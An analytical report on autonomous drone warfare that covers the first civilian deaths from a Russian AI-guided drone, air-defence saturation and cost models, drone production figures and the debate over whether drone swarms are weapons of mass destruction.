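On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. According to Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Ukrainian investigators and drone experts believe operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then choose an exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. Instead it hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone had failed to get round a nearby building.

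Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that no person was steering the drone. It was one of about six Molniyas, none of which was sending radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, but did find cameras and small Nvidia computers. They said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and contained pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. New York Times reporters saw two other drones of this kind and photographed their computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the account of that drone relies on Ukrainian officials and experts.

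It is less clear than the headlines suggest whether the drone was autonomous under the American definition. The propane tanks at the petrol station might count as a specific group of targets selected by the operators, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If the software would have attacked similar tanks anywhere it found them, the drone was choosing its own target. In either case, no person picked the exact point of attack or could stop the drone when it went wrong.

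The attack also shows why hit rates are a poor measure of harm. The drone killed three people when it failed to reach the tanks, but it counts as zero in the expression for expected targets destroyed.

Bondar called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killed civilians. CSIS's April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true, because casualties include the wounded and any earlier deaths may not be as well documented.

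### Ground robots

Ukraine also uses many ground robots, but people steer them. President Zelensky announced in 2026 that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. He said that the Russian soldiers surrendered and that Ukraine suffered no casualties. According to The Decoder, the robot models involved completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of the year, or about 245 a day.

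Ground robots are used for attacks, but some of their missions are to carry supplies, evacuate wounded soldiers, or lay or clear mines. There are also far fewer ground robots than flying drones, of which Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands every month.

The Decoder warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous" and compares the capture of the position with an earlier assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Ukraine attacked Russian positions there with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, also without infantry. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, but operators controlled all of them manually from a distance.

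Ground is harder to cross than air. A drone can fly in a nearly straight line over a ditch, a fallen tree or a minefield, while a robot has to find a way round or through. Tall grass can hide both the next obstacle and the enemy from a camera a metre above the ground. Autonomous navigation is therefore harder for a ground robot than for a drone. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly explored it for ground vehicles.

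Remote control has its own limit, because radio waves at the frequencies that robots commonly use travel roughly in straight lines. Over smooth, open ground, the greatest distance between two antennas that can still reach each other is approximately:

**distance in kilometres = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)**

where h₁ and h₂ are the antennas' heights in metres. An operator with a four-metre mast could reach a robot with a one-metre antenna at about 12 km, but a drone flying at 100 metres at about 49 km. Hills, woods and buildings shorten the robot's range much more than the drone's. A flying relay can restore contact, though CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable.

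Greater autonomy would let robots operate without the radio link, but it would make some situations harder to handle. When the Russian soldiers surrendered, the robots' operators could see this and hold fire. An autonomous robot would have to recognise surrender by itself, and a frightened soldier may not make the gesture its developers expected.

### Is human control a technical limit?

According to CSIS's 2025 report, autonomy was absent from Ukraine mainly because AI was not yet good enough. Another reason was that Ukrainian forces wanted people to make the decision to attack, on ethical and strategic grounds, and planned in the long term to automate everything else. If they would keep a person in the loop even with perfect software, part of the limit comes from their restraint and would remain as the technology improves.

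Their position may already be changing. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets by themselves. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

Russia gives stronger evidence that technical limits are not the only reason people remain in control. It had similar computers and the same kinds of recognition software, yet it sent the V2U into combat and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. CSIS describes Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries observe. Russia did not need the software to meet Ukrainian standards of reliability before using it.

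People still choose the targets in most drone attacks, including Russian ones. Both armies have good reasons to change this. Pilots are prime targets for the enemy, jamming cuts their links, and CSIS estimates that one FPV attack typically occupies three to six people. If software could choose targets as well as people do, an army with little concern for civilians would probably have replaced far more pilots. This suggests that poor target recognition still makes attacks less effective. Price may also matter, because the Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars, while the first Molniya reportedly cost only about $300 in total.

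Friendly fire gives even a ruthless army a reason to want accurate target recognition. Near the front, a drone that attacks any lorry may destroy one of its own side's lorries. That danger disappears in an enemy city far from the attacker's troops, where better recognition would protect only people the attacker may not care about.

An attacker who does not care whom it kills can also treat many recognition errors as successes. In the earlier example, 20 of the software's alarms, or two-thirds, were wrong. If those 20 objects were cars and buses, an attacker willing to destroy any vehicle would not count the alarms as mistakes. Long War Journal suggests that in the Velykyi Burluk attack, either the V2U could not distinguish civilian from military targets or its programmers had told it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets.

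Even if an attacker does not care what its drone hits, the drone still has to reach the area, find something to attack and avoid walls. An attacker that wants to win battles also wastes weapons when it destroys buses instead of artillery.

McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield by September 2026. She thinks hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly operate there within a few years, and fears that military pressure will push aside human judgement about whom to spare. If drones recognised targets better, the number of targets destroyed would probably rise more for an army that now holds its drones back to avoid mistakes than for an attacker that already accepts those mistakes.

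## How many get through the defences?

A drone that recognises targets perfectly still has to reach them. In the earlier example of a force with 600 drones, the binding limit was the share that got through, which was only 20%. Ukrainian counts from May to November 2026 imply that about 8% to 25% of Russia's long-range drones got through, depending on the month and which drones are counted.

### Kinds of defence

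A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone receives on. It can affect many drones at once and uses no ammunition. Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, calls jamming the most important anti-drone tool of the war in Ukraine (2026). Jamming works only on drones that need a radio signal, and some piloted drones instead receive commands through a trailing glass fibre up to 40 km long.

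Guns and missiles destroy the drone itself. Gun ammunition is cheap, but a shell takes two or three seconds to travel two kilometres, and a propeller-driven Shahed flies at least 100 metres in that time. Guns therefore work best at short range, against drones on a steady course. Missiles can correct their course and reach much farther, but they cost far more than shells and take longer to build. Both require the defender to detect the drone first, and Choussat notes that small, low-flying drones are hard to distinguish from birds and trees on radar.

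Interceptor drones are small aircraft that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. They cost much less than missiles, and factories can build them quickly. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in May 2026 that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled in four months. But an interceptor has to be fast enough to catch its target. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) describes the search for new designs after Russia began using jet-powered Shaheds in large numbers.

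A laser heats one spot on a drone until a part fails. Each shot costs little more than the electricity it uses, but the beam has to stay on the same drone for several seconds, and fog, rain and smoke weaken it. If a laser needs five seconds per drone and the attackers spend one minute within its range, the laser can stop at most 12 of them.

High-power microwave weapons emit a burst of radio energy that disrupts or burns out electronics, and one burst can disable several drones. The energy spreads as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter. Buildings also block much of the energy, and Choussat gives this as a reason why it would be difficult to protect a city with electromagnetic weapons.

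Nets over roads and positions catch small drones or keep them at a distance. They need no warning or ammunition, but they protect only what is under them and do little against a 50 kg warhead.

Jamming the operator's link does not stop an autonomous drone, and jamming satellite signals has less effect on a drone that navigates by camera. Terminal guidance already gives Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 some of this protection. Autonomy does not protect against the other defences. Bullets and nets stop a drone whether a person or software is steering it, and microwaves damage the electronics that an autonomous drone depends on. Decoys may even work better when no person is watching the camera feed.

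### The saturation model

A simple model shows why the size of an attack matters. Suppose that a defence can engage at most C attackers in the time available and stops each one it engages with probability k. If N drones attack, the expected number that get through is:

**(1 − k) × N, if N is at most C**

**N − k × C, if N is greater than C**

In the second case the defence fires at only C drones and stops kC of them on average. The table uses C = 100 and k = 0.9.

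| Attackers | Engaged | Stopped | Get through | Share that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 300 | 100 | 90 | 210 | 70% |

For attacks of up to 100 drones, the attacker has to send ten more drones to get one more through. Beyond 100, every additional drone gets through. Saturation also changes which improvement helps the defender most. Against 300 drones, a perfect hit rate would only reduce the number getting through from 210 to 200, while doubling C would reduce it to 120.

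C is smaller when the attackers are faster, because the defenders have less time to engage them. Radar has a horizon much like a radio's, so a radar ten metres above flat ground first detects a drone flying at 50 metres from about 42 km away. A propeller-driven Shahed takes about 14 minutes to cover that distance. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) describes the Geran-4 as roughly three times as fast, which would leave less than five minutes. If each engagement took as long as it does against the Shahed, C would fall from 100 to about 33, and 70 of 100 attackers would get through instead of ten.

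The model assumes that every attacker is worth stopping. But Russian strikes in 2026 usually begin with many hundreds of attack drones and decoys sent to saturate the defences, according to an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported by Breaking Defense. Suppose that 100 armed drones and 100 decoys arrive together and the defenders cannot tell them apart. In the model, 110 get through, of which about 55 are armed. If the armed drones had come alone, ten would have got through.

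Other simplifications make the defence look worse than it is. When few drones attack, the defenders can fire again at those they missed, and two independent attempts, each with a 90% chance of success, would stop 99% of the drones. Some of the drones that get through will also miss or break down. Treating k as fixed can make the defence look better than it is, because crews tire, weather changes and an attacker may destroy part of the defence first.

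The model also treats a country as a single defended place. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026) found that Ukraine stopped 93–96% of drones during the largest strikes of mid-June and early July, but only 90.1% over June as a whole. The rate was lower in smaller attacks on scattered targets. If all these attacks had met the same defence, the model would predict a higher rate in the smaller ones. However, the large strikes were aimed mainly at Kyiv, where defences are probably much denser than elsewhere. If so, a few dozen drones may have been too many for a smaller town's defences, even though 600 in a night did not saturate Kyiv's.

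### Interception rates in Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukraine's air force publishes a count after each attack. Welsch, a data analyst, compiles these counts in a monthly monitor, published with Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, and compares them with his own database of strikes on civilian targets. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%”* quotes the monitor's figures for 2025. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* each give a count by Ukraine's General Staff for autumn 2026.

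The other large test came in the Gulf. After the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at neighbouring states until a ceasefire on 8 April. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) took about half of the strikes. *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports the UAE defence ministry's figures.

| Period | What the count covers | Share stopped | Source |
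|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, February 2025 | Long-range drones | 98% | Unmanned Airspace |
| Ukraine, October 2025 | Long-range drones | 80% | Unmanned Airspace |
| Ukraine, May 2026 | Long-range drones | 91.5% | Welsch |
| Ukraine, July 2026 | Long-range drones | 86.8% | Welsch |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | Shahed types, with no mention of decoys | 75% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| Ukraine, 22–28 November 2026 | Shaheds, Gerberas and decoys | about 83% | UA.News |
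| UAE, to 8 March 2026 | All drones detected | 94% | Breaking Defense |

A small change in these percentages can mean a large change in how many drones get through. When Ukraine's rate fell from 98% to 80%, the share of drones that got through rose tenfold, from 2% to 20%. The rate fell from 90.1% in June 2026 to 86.8% in July, and about 160 more drones got through in July than would have at June's rate.

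Jet engines explain much of the later decline. In October, Ukraine stopped 89% of conventional Shaheds but only 66% of jet-powered ones. In the last full week of November, it stopped 77% of the jet-powered drones, which made up nearly 60% of all drones launched. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet-powered drones and about 70 others got through that week.

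Rates from different counts are hard to compare, mainly because of decoys. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) classes only 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched that month as strike drones. Ukraine's rate for stopping drones of all types in December was 81%. If that figure counts every decoy as stopped, the rate for strike drones would be about 68%. The November figures also count a drone as stopped if jamming sends it off course, though it may still hit something.

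Outsiders can check hits more easily than interceptions, because a burning warehouse is harder to hide than a drone wreck in a field. Welsch's database lists 485 objects hit by drones in June 2026, and by the official count 571 drones got past the defences that month. The two figures are compatible, but this is a weak check because one drone can damage several objects and many hits may go unreported.

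The Gulf figures have had less scrutiny. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), published by Janes, reports them as claims by the armed forces. CSIS uses the same total of 1,422 drones for the UAE, so its dataset is probably not an independent count. The UAE published less detail after the first ten days, and the Elrom Center (2026) at Tel Aviv University warns that wartime conditions limited access to complete data. Results also varied between countries. Qatar said on 3 March that it had intercepted 24 of 39 drones, or 62% (Reuters, 2026). Bahrain said it had destroyed 91 drones but did not say how many had attacked.

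These rates don't apply to the small drones used near the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) says that Ukrainian forces also stopped more than 43,000 of these that month, but it doesn't say how many Russia launched. Most of the long-range drones were not autonomous weapons, but their losses are still informative because most of the defences that stopped them would work just as well against a drone that picked its own target.

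### Cost exchange

A defender can stop most attackers and still lose in the long run if each interception costs too much. Most published estimates price a propeller-driven Shahed at between $20,000 and $50,000. A modern Patriot interceptor, an American missile designed mainly to stop aircraft and other missiles, costs about $4 million, about the same as 80 to 200 Shaheds. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* concludes that Iran used its Shaheds less to cause direct military damage than to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up costly interceptors.

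Cheaper defences can reverse the cost ratio. Ukrainian interceptor drones generally cost a few thousand dollars. If one costs $3,000 and one in three hits, the defender spends $9,000 for each Shahed destroyed. If each Shahed costs $35,000 and 90% are intercepted, the attacker must launch an average of ten, costing $350,000, for each one that gets through.

Comparing the price of the interceptor with the price of the drone leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. If a Shahed drone is about to hit equipment worth $20 million and a Patriot missile has a 90% chance of stopping it, firing the $4 million missile saves $18 million of equipment on average. The Shahed's price doesn't affect that decision, but it matters over a long war because it affects how many more drones the attacker can afford to send.

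Stocks matter because a defender can fire only the missiles that have already been built, however much money it has. Lockheed Martin delivered roughly 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia builds around 3,000 jet-powered attack drones a month, though a shortage of Russian jet engines has forced it to import expensive ones from China. A Patriot interceptor used against a drone is also no longer available against a ballistic missile, which few other weapons can stop.

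Ukraine has already had such a shortage. Its interception rate for ballistic missiles averaged 37% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell to 17% in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) thinks the fall is probably connected to the large number of interceptors that defenders fired during the war with Iran. In major attacks on 15 June, 2 July and 6 July, the rate was 44%, 17% and zero. If defenders cannot replace the interceptors they fire, a high rate on the first night of a war is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on the tenth.

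Attackers can build up stocks too. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in August that Russia was holding back about 6,200 long-range drones for larger strikes in autumn and winter. If Russia launched them over a few nights instead of several weeks, they would be far more likely to saturate the defences. Welsch urges some caution about the estimate, because serial numbers on the drones Russia had launched suggested that it had built no large stockpile by the middle of the year.

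### When both sides buy more

If only the attacker buys more drones, more will get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides expand, who benefits may depend on how much they already have. They find that in several kinds of conflict, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

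In their model of a ground invasion, the front has ten points, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force at any of them. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. At each point under attack, every unit of defending force cancels two units of attacking force. The table shows the results when both sides have the same total force.

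| Units on each side | Defending force at each point | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At first the attacker gains from gaps in a thin defence. As both forces grow, the defender fills the gaps until no point is weak enough to break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call that stage defensive saturation, which is almost the opposite of drones saturating a defence.

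The pattern appears when a fully defended point holds, the defender can eventually defend every point fully, the attacker can find weak points before then, and success depends on breaking through somewhere. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for this case:

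**expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)**

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. If the attack and the defence grow by the same factor, the share that gets through stays the same, but the target suffers more hits. With 100 missiles, 200 interceptors, P = 0.7 and Q = 1, nine missiles hit. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 90 hit. The same is true in the saturation model. If 600 drones attack a defence that can engage 200, 420 get through, which is twice as many as in the earlier example.

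Unlike the saturation model, the formula also shows that the defence becomes less effective well before it runs out of interceptors. If the attacker doubles its force to 200 missiles and the defender adds no interceptors, the defender has only one interceptor for each missile instead of two, and the number of hits rises from nine to 60.

Defensive drones might do better than missiles. They could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several drones in turn, which might let a defender close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that large numbers would eventually favour the defence in this case. They also assume that the defence relies mainly on drones, so the argument applies less to one that relies on guns.

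Fewer Russian drones got past Ukraine's defences in early 2026 as the supply of interceptor drones grew. In November 2025, 884 got through, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. In May 2026, 634 did, although Russia launched about 7,500 that month, roughly 2,000 more than in November. Deliveries of interceptor drones had grown 2.6 times in four months. The interceptors and their crews may also have improved, so the larger supply may not be the only reason. A country also has far more places to protect than a ship does, and the lower interception rates against scattered attacks suggest that many gaps remain.

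Jet-powered drones then changed the contest in a way that can't be predicted from the number of weapons on each side. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish buying more of the same weapons from technical changes that alter how much each weapon achieves. A faster drone is a technical change, because existing interceptors can be too slow to catch it, however many the defender owns. Faster interceptors could restore the defender's advantage, and the rise in interceptions of jet-powered drones between October and late November may be an early sign that this is happening.

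Defence is therefore a technical limit on autonomous weapons, but defenders have to keep updating their defences to maintain it. Every drone has to cross the space around its target, where something can hit it, and better software will not change that. But the share that get through can rise or fall by ten percentage points or more within a few months.

Governments restrict where and when their forces may shoot down or jam drones, because falling debris can kill people and jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft. In November 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record delays or refusals of counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). In his memo, he said that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection.

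An attacker can also choose a target that nobody has prepared to defend. Kyiv's defences took years of war to build, and most cities have nothing like them. In a city without them, breakdowns and bad weather might stop more drones than the defenders do.

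## Can a swarm become a weapon of mass destruction?

The damage to a poorly defended target depends mainly on how many weapons the attacker can launch. Some researchers argue that a large enough swarm of small autonomous drones would belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The idea reached a wide audience in November 2017 through *Slaughterbots*, a short film by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In the film, a salesman claims $25 million worth of tiny drones could kill half a city.

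### Kallenborn's case for the label

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and terrorism, made the most detailed case in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force. His argument has four steps:

1. The harm a swarm can do grows with the number of drones, and nothing fixes a maximum number.
2. A very large swarm has to choose its own targets, because people cannot keep up with it.
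3. Software cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers.
4. Governments set weapons of mass destruction apart because they can kill very many people and cannot spare civilians, so the same treatment should apply to these swarms.

The conclusion covers only armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves. If people choose the targets, Kallenborn sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range weapon. He also concedes that, unlike traditional weapons of mass destruction, swarms kill with ordinary explosions or bullets rather than disease, poison or radiation.

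A large enough swarm can cause mass casualties, but that alone does not make it a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn's example of 10,000 drones with large bombs would pass almost any casualty threshold, but so would enough rifles. In *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (2020), he suggests a working minimum of 1,000 drones, each with a hand grenade's worth of explosive, and admits that the number is arbitrary. Together, those drones would carry about 180 kg of explosive, less than one Magura V5 drone boat can carry. If such a swarm deserves a special label, it must be because of the number of separate targets it can reach at once, not its explosive power.

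For the second step, Kallenborn cites a 2017 study of US Air Force drone operators in which about a third of a focus group showed signs of burnout. The need for operators may limit a swarm a lot or a little, depending on what they have to do. Suppose software proposes the targets and a person takes ten seconds to approve or reject each one. Ten thousand decisions would take one person about 28 hours, but 28 people could make them in an hour. An army could easily find 28 people, although ten seconds leaves little time for judgement. A state could therefore have people approve every target and still attack on a very large scale, as long as its radio links worked.

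The third step requires software to judge whether a person is a lawful target, as well as to recognise objects. Software may learn to tell a rake from a rifle, but a man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier may be too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Kallenborn considers the opposing view of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks machines might one day spare civilians better than people do. Arkin argues that a robot feels no fear or anger and can hold its fire when in doubt, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots it first. Kallenborn replies that several of these advantages would matter only if the robot had nearly human judgement.

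He is less consistent about how long the problem will last. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he calls such swarms "inherently unable" to distinguish military from civilian targets. In his longer study, he says only that they will be unable to do so in the near term. If the study is right, a swarm with better software might no longer count as a weapon of mass destruction, even though it could kill just as many people.

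### Russell and the missing operators

Russell (2022) argues that a million rifles need a million people to fire them, but a few people could launch as many autonomous weapons as they can obtain if no weapon needs its own supervisor. He expects "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction" and warns that a conflict could grow from ten casualties to 100,000 without crossing any obvious threshold.

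Russell's word "selective" puts him at odds with Kallenborn, who wants the label "weapon of mass destruction" because the weapons cannot choose targets properly. Russell fears that they could choose very well, for example by attacking only people of a certain age, sex or ethnic group. He thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental attacks on civilians. Both dangers could exist together, because software may recognise a visible trait far more easily than it can work out whether somebody is a lawful target.

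The need for crews limits the size of drone attacks today. CSIS estimates that one FPV attack occupies three to six people, which implies that 10,000 simultaneous attacks would occupy 30,000 to 60,000. Autonomy would remove the pilots, but someone would still have to transport, prepare and launch the drones. If that took 20 minutes of one person's time per drone, 10,000 drones would need about 3,300 hours of work, or 33 hours for a team of 100. Automated launching could reduce this. Russell is right that autonomy removes much of the labour, but his claim that someone could launch "as many as you want" goes too far.

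In 2019 Russell joined a small group of people for and against a ban to look for a compromise. They considered setting a minimum size for autonomous weapons, which would rule out the small antipersonnel drones that are easiest to produce in huge numbers but let states keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell thought this would be better than nothing, but feared it would make people accept the principle of machines deciding whom to kill.

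### Scharre's reply to the film

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and later joined the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film "very much science fiction". He objected mainly that it left out the defenders. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch small drones, and he thought even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would prevent terrorists from improvising such weapons. Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018 that they still thought autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction.

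The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence for each side. Nets now cover roads near the front, much as Scharre expected, but drones still cause most of the casualties there, even though soldiers know they are coming. Kallenborn accepts the point about defences, citing a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. He concludes that swarms would be a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons because an enemy might expect to stop them.

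The film's price was also far too low. Killing half of a city of one million with one drone per victim would take 500,000 drones, so $25 million would be enough only if each cost $50. The same money buys 50,000 drones at $500 each, which Choussat gives as the price of a front-line attack drone, or 5,000 at the $5,000 that the Pentagon pays, and many of them would fail.

Predictions that the technology was decades away have also held up poorly. Russell recalls that in 2017 the Russian ambassador at the Geneva talks angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russia sent the V2U into combat a little over seven years later. Around 2020 a commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argued that nobody seemed to be developing the film's drones publicly, which suggested that they were "not so easy or useful".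 The V2U weakens the claim that nobody was developing such drones, but it doesn't settle whether the film's drones would be easy or useful, because it is a larger drone that Russia built for the battlefield.

### What the United Nations definition covers

The usual United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948 (Kallenborn says 1946), and the General Assembly repeated it in 1977. It covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to those of the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed.

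Whether a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction depends on which such weapon it is compared with. Matching the Hiroshima bomb's blast area, an idealised measure, would take thousands of Shahed-sized warheads. Chemical weapons set a lower standard. According to Kallenborn's study, gas caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths in the First World War, which is roughly 370,000 casualties a year over three and a half years.

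Ordinary drones may already be causing casualties at a similar rate. Fedorov claimed in mid-2026 that Ukrainian drones had hit more than 800,000 Russian targets that year and helped to kill or seriously wound about 167,000 soldiers. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* warns that outsiders can hardly verify such figures. If they are right and cover about half a year, the annual rate is about 330,000. But people piloted most of those drones, one attack at a time, and the casualties built up over months, whereas an atomic bomb can kill a comparable number of people in a day. The definition doesn't specify a period over which to measure destruction, and much of the disagreement about drones depends on which period is used.

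Kallenborn himself finds the definition too loose. Some poisons that count as chemical or biological weapons have mostly killed single victims, so a handgun could count as "comparable" to them. Other definitions don't solve the problem. A review he cites found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone, some based on the type of weapon and others on its effects.

Another objection is that the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" misleads people. It puts a gas shell and a hydrogen bomb in one category, and critics say this helped the American government win support for invading Iraq in 2003. Kallenborn answers with a 2012 poll about the civil war in Syria. Only 17% of Americans who responded favoured military intervention, but 63% did if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. He argues that the broader phrase had not confused anyone, since the question named chemical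 weapons. The poll is weaker evidence than he suggests, because politicians had been calling chemical weapons "weapons of mass destruction" for decades, which may be why people feared them so much.

Calling swarms weapons of mass destruction could have legal effects, because two treaties that ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit do not define the term and so might apply to swarms. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer who served on a United Nations advisory body on AI, also hopes that the stigma would discourage states from using them. In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, she applies the label only to swarms large enough to do comparable damage. Any rule would then need to set a minimum size, and Kallenborn admits that a limit of 1,000 drones might lead states to build swarms of 999. Inspectors would also struggle to tell an autonomous swarm from a piloted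 one, because much of the difference is in the software.

### How many drones can states build?

Kallenborn's first step assumes that states can build huge numbers of drones, and Ukraine has shown that they can. Independent analysts estimate that Ukraine built about four million drones in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2024, and expect it to build five or six million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026).

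Ukrainian claims are higher. The country's security council said in January that more than 160 companies could together make over eight million FPV drones a year (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gives a figure of eight to nine million for 2026 (*Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, UA.News, 2026). President Zelensky speaks of ten million drones of all kinds. These figures mix capacity, plans and actual output, which probably explains much of the spread.

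Growth figures can also be misleading. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry rose to almost 3.7 times their earlier level. That is an increase of about 270%, in deliveries rather than production.

TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate for Russia. The American figure comes from the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, whose early results appear in Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026).

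| Country | Number of drones | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 5–6 million in 2026 | Aerial and naval drones, analysts' forecast | TechRadar |
| Ukraine | More than 8 million a year | FPV drones only, claimed capacity | *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* |
| Russia | 1.2–1.8 million a year | All drones, Ukrainian intelligence estimate | TechRadar |
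| China | About 2 million a year | Mostly civilian drones for beginners | TechRadar |
| United States | About 3,000 shipped by early June 2026 | Attack drones from one programme | Tech Times |

The United States is far behind because it started late. By early June it had ordered 20,000 of the 30,000 drones planned under the programme, and only one company had completed its order. Later that month officials said they had ordered all 30,000. dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* also reports a goal of more than 200,000 by 2027, with the price falling from $5,000 to about $3,000 each. So far the Pentagon has sent its forces in the Middle East mainly counter-drone equipment. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that only about 1,300 of the more than 25,000 systems it delivered there in 2026 were one-way attack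 drones.

China matters more than its position in the table suggests, because other countries' factories depend on its parts. Travis Metz, who runs the American programme, told Reuters that the "vast majority" of the drones the United States had bought earlier probably had Chinese motors. Forsal's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom* (2026), a Polish report on the interview, says that new American rules exclude Chinese motors and battery packs. Until other suppliers catch up, China could reduce drone production in several countries at once by stopping exports of parts. The shortage would be a technical limit for the buyers, but it would depend on China's choice.

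Drones also need explosives. If eight million drones a year each carried one kilogram, they would use 8,000 tonnes of explosives, with about half the energy of the Hiroshima bomb spread over the year. Money is another constraint. Ukraine asked its partners for $60 billion in military support and investment for 2026, and Zelensky says that doubling output to 20 million drones depends on their help.

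Even so, manufacturing capacity is no longer a tight limit for a country that produces drones at Ukraine's rate. Eight million drones a year is about 22,000 a day, or 22 times Kallenborn's suggested minimum for a swarm of mass destruction. Ukraine cannot launch a year's output at once, because its forces continuously use up drones at the front. A state at peace could stockpile them, though batteries age and designs quickly become outdated.

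### Light shows, trials and combat

Intel's drone light shows are poor evidence that swarms can grow quickly, though Kallenborn's article for the Modern War Institute cites them as such. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. In a typical show, software plans every drone's path before take-off, and the drones follow their paths without deciding anything together. Kallenborn's own study says that drones following preprogrammed behaviour are "drones en masse", not a swarm.

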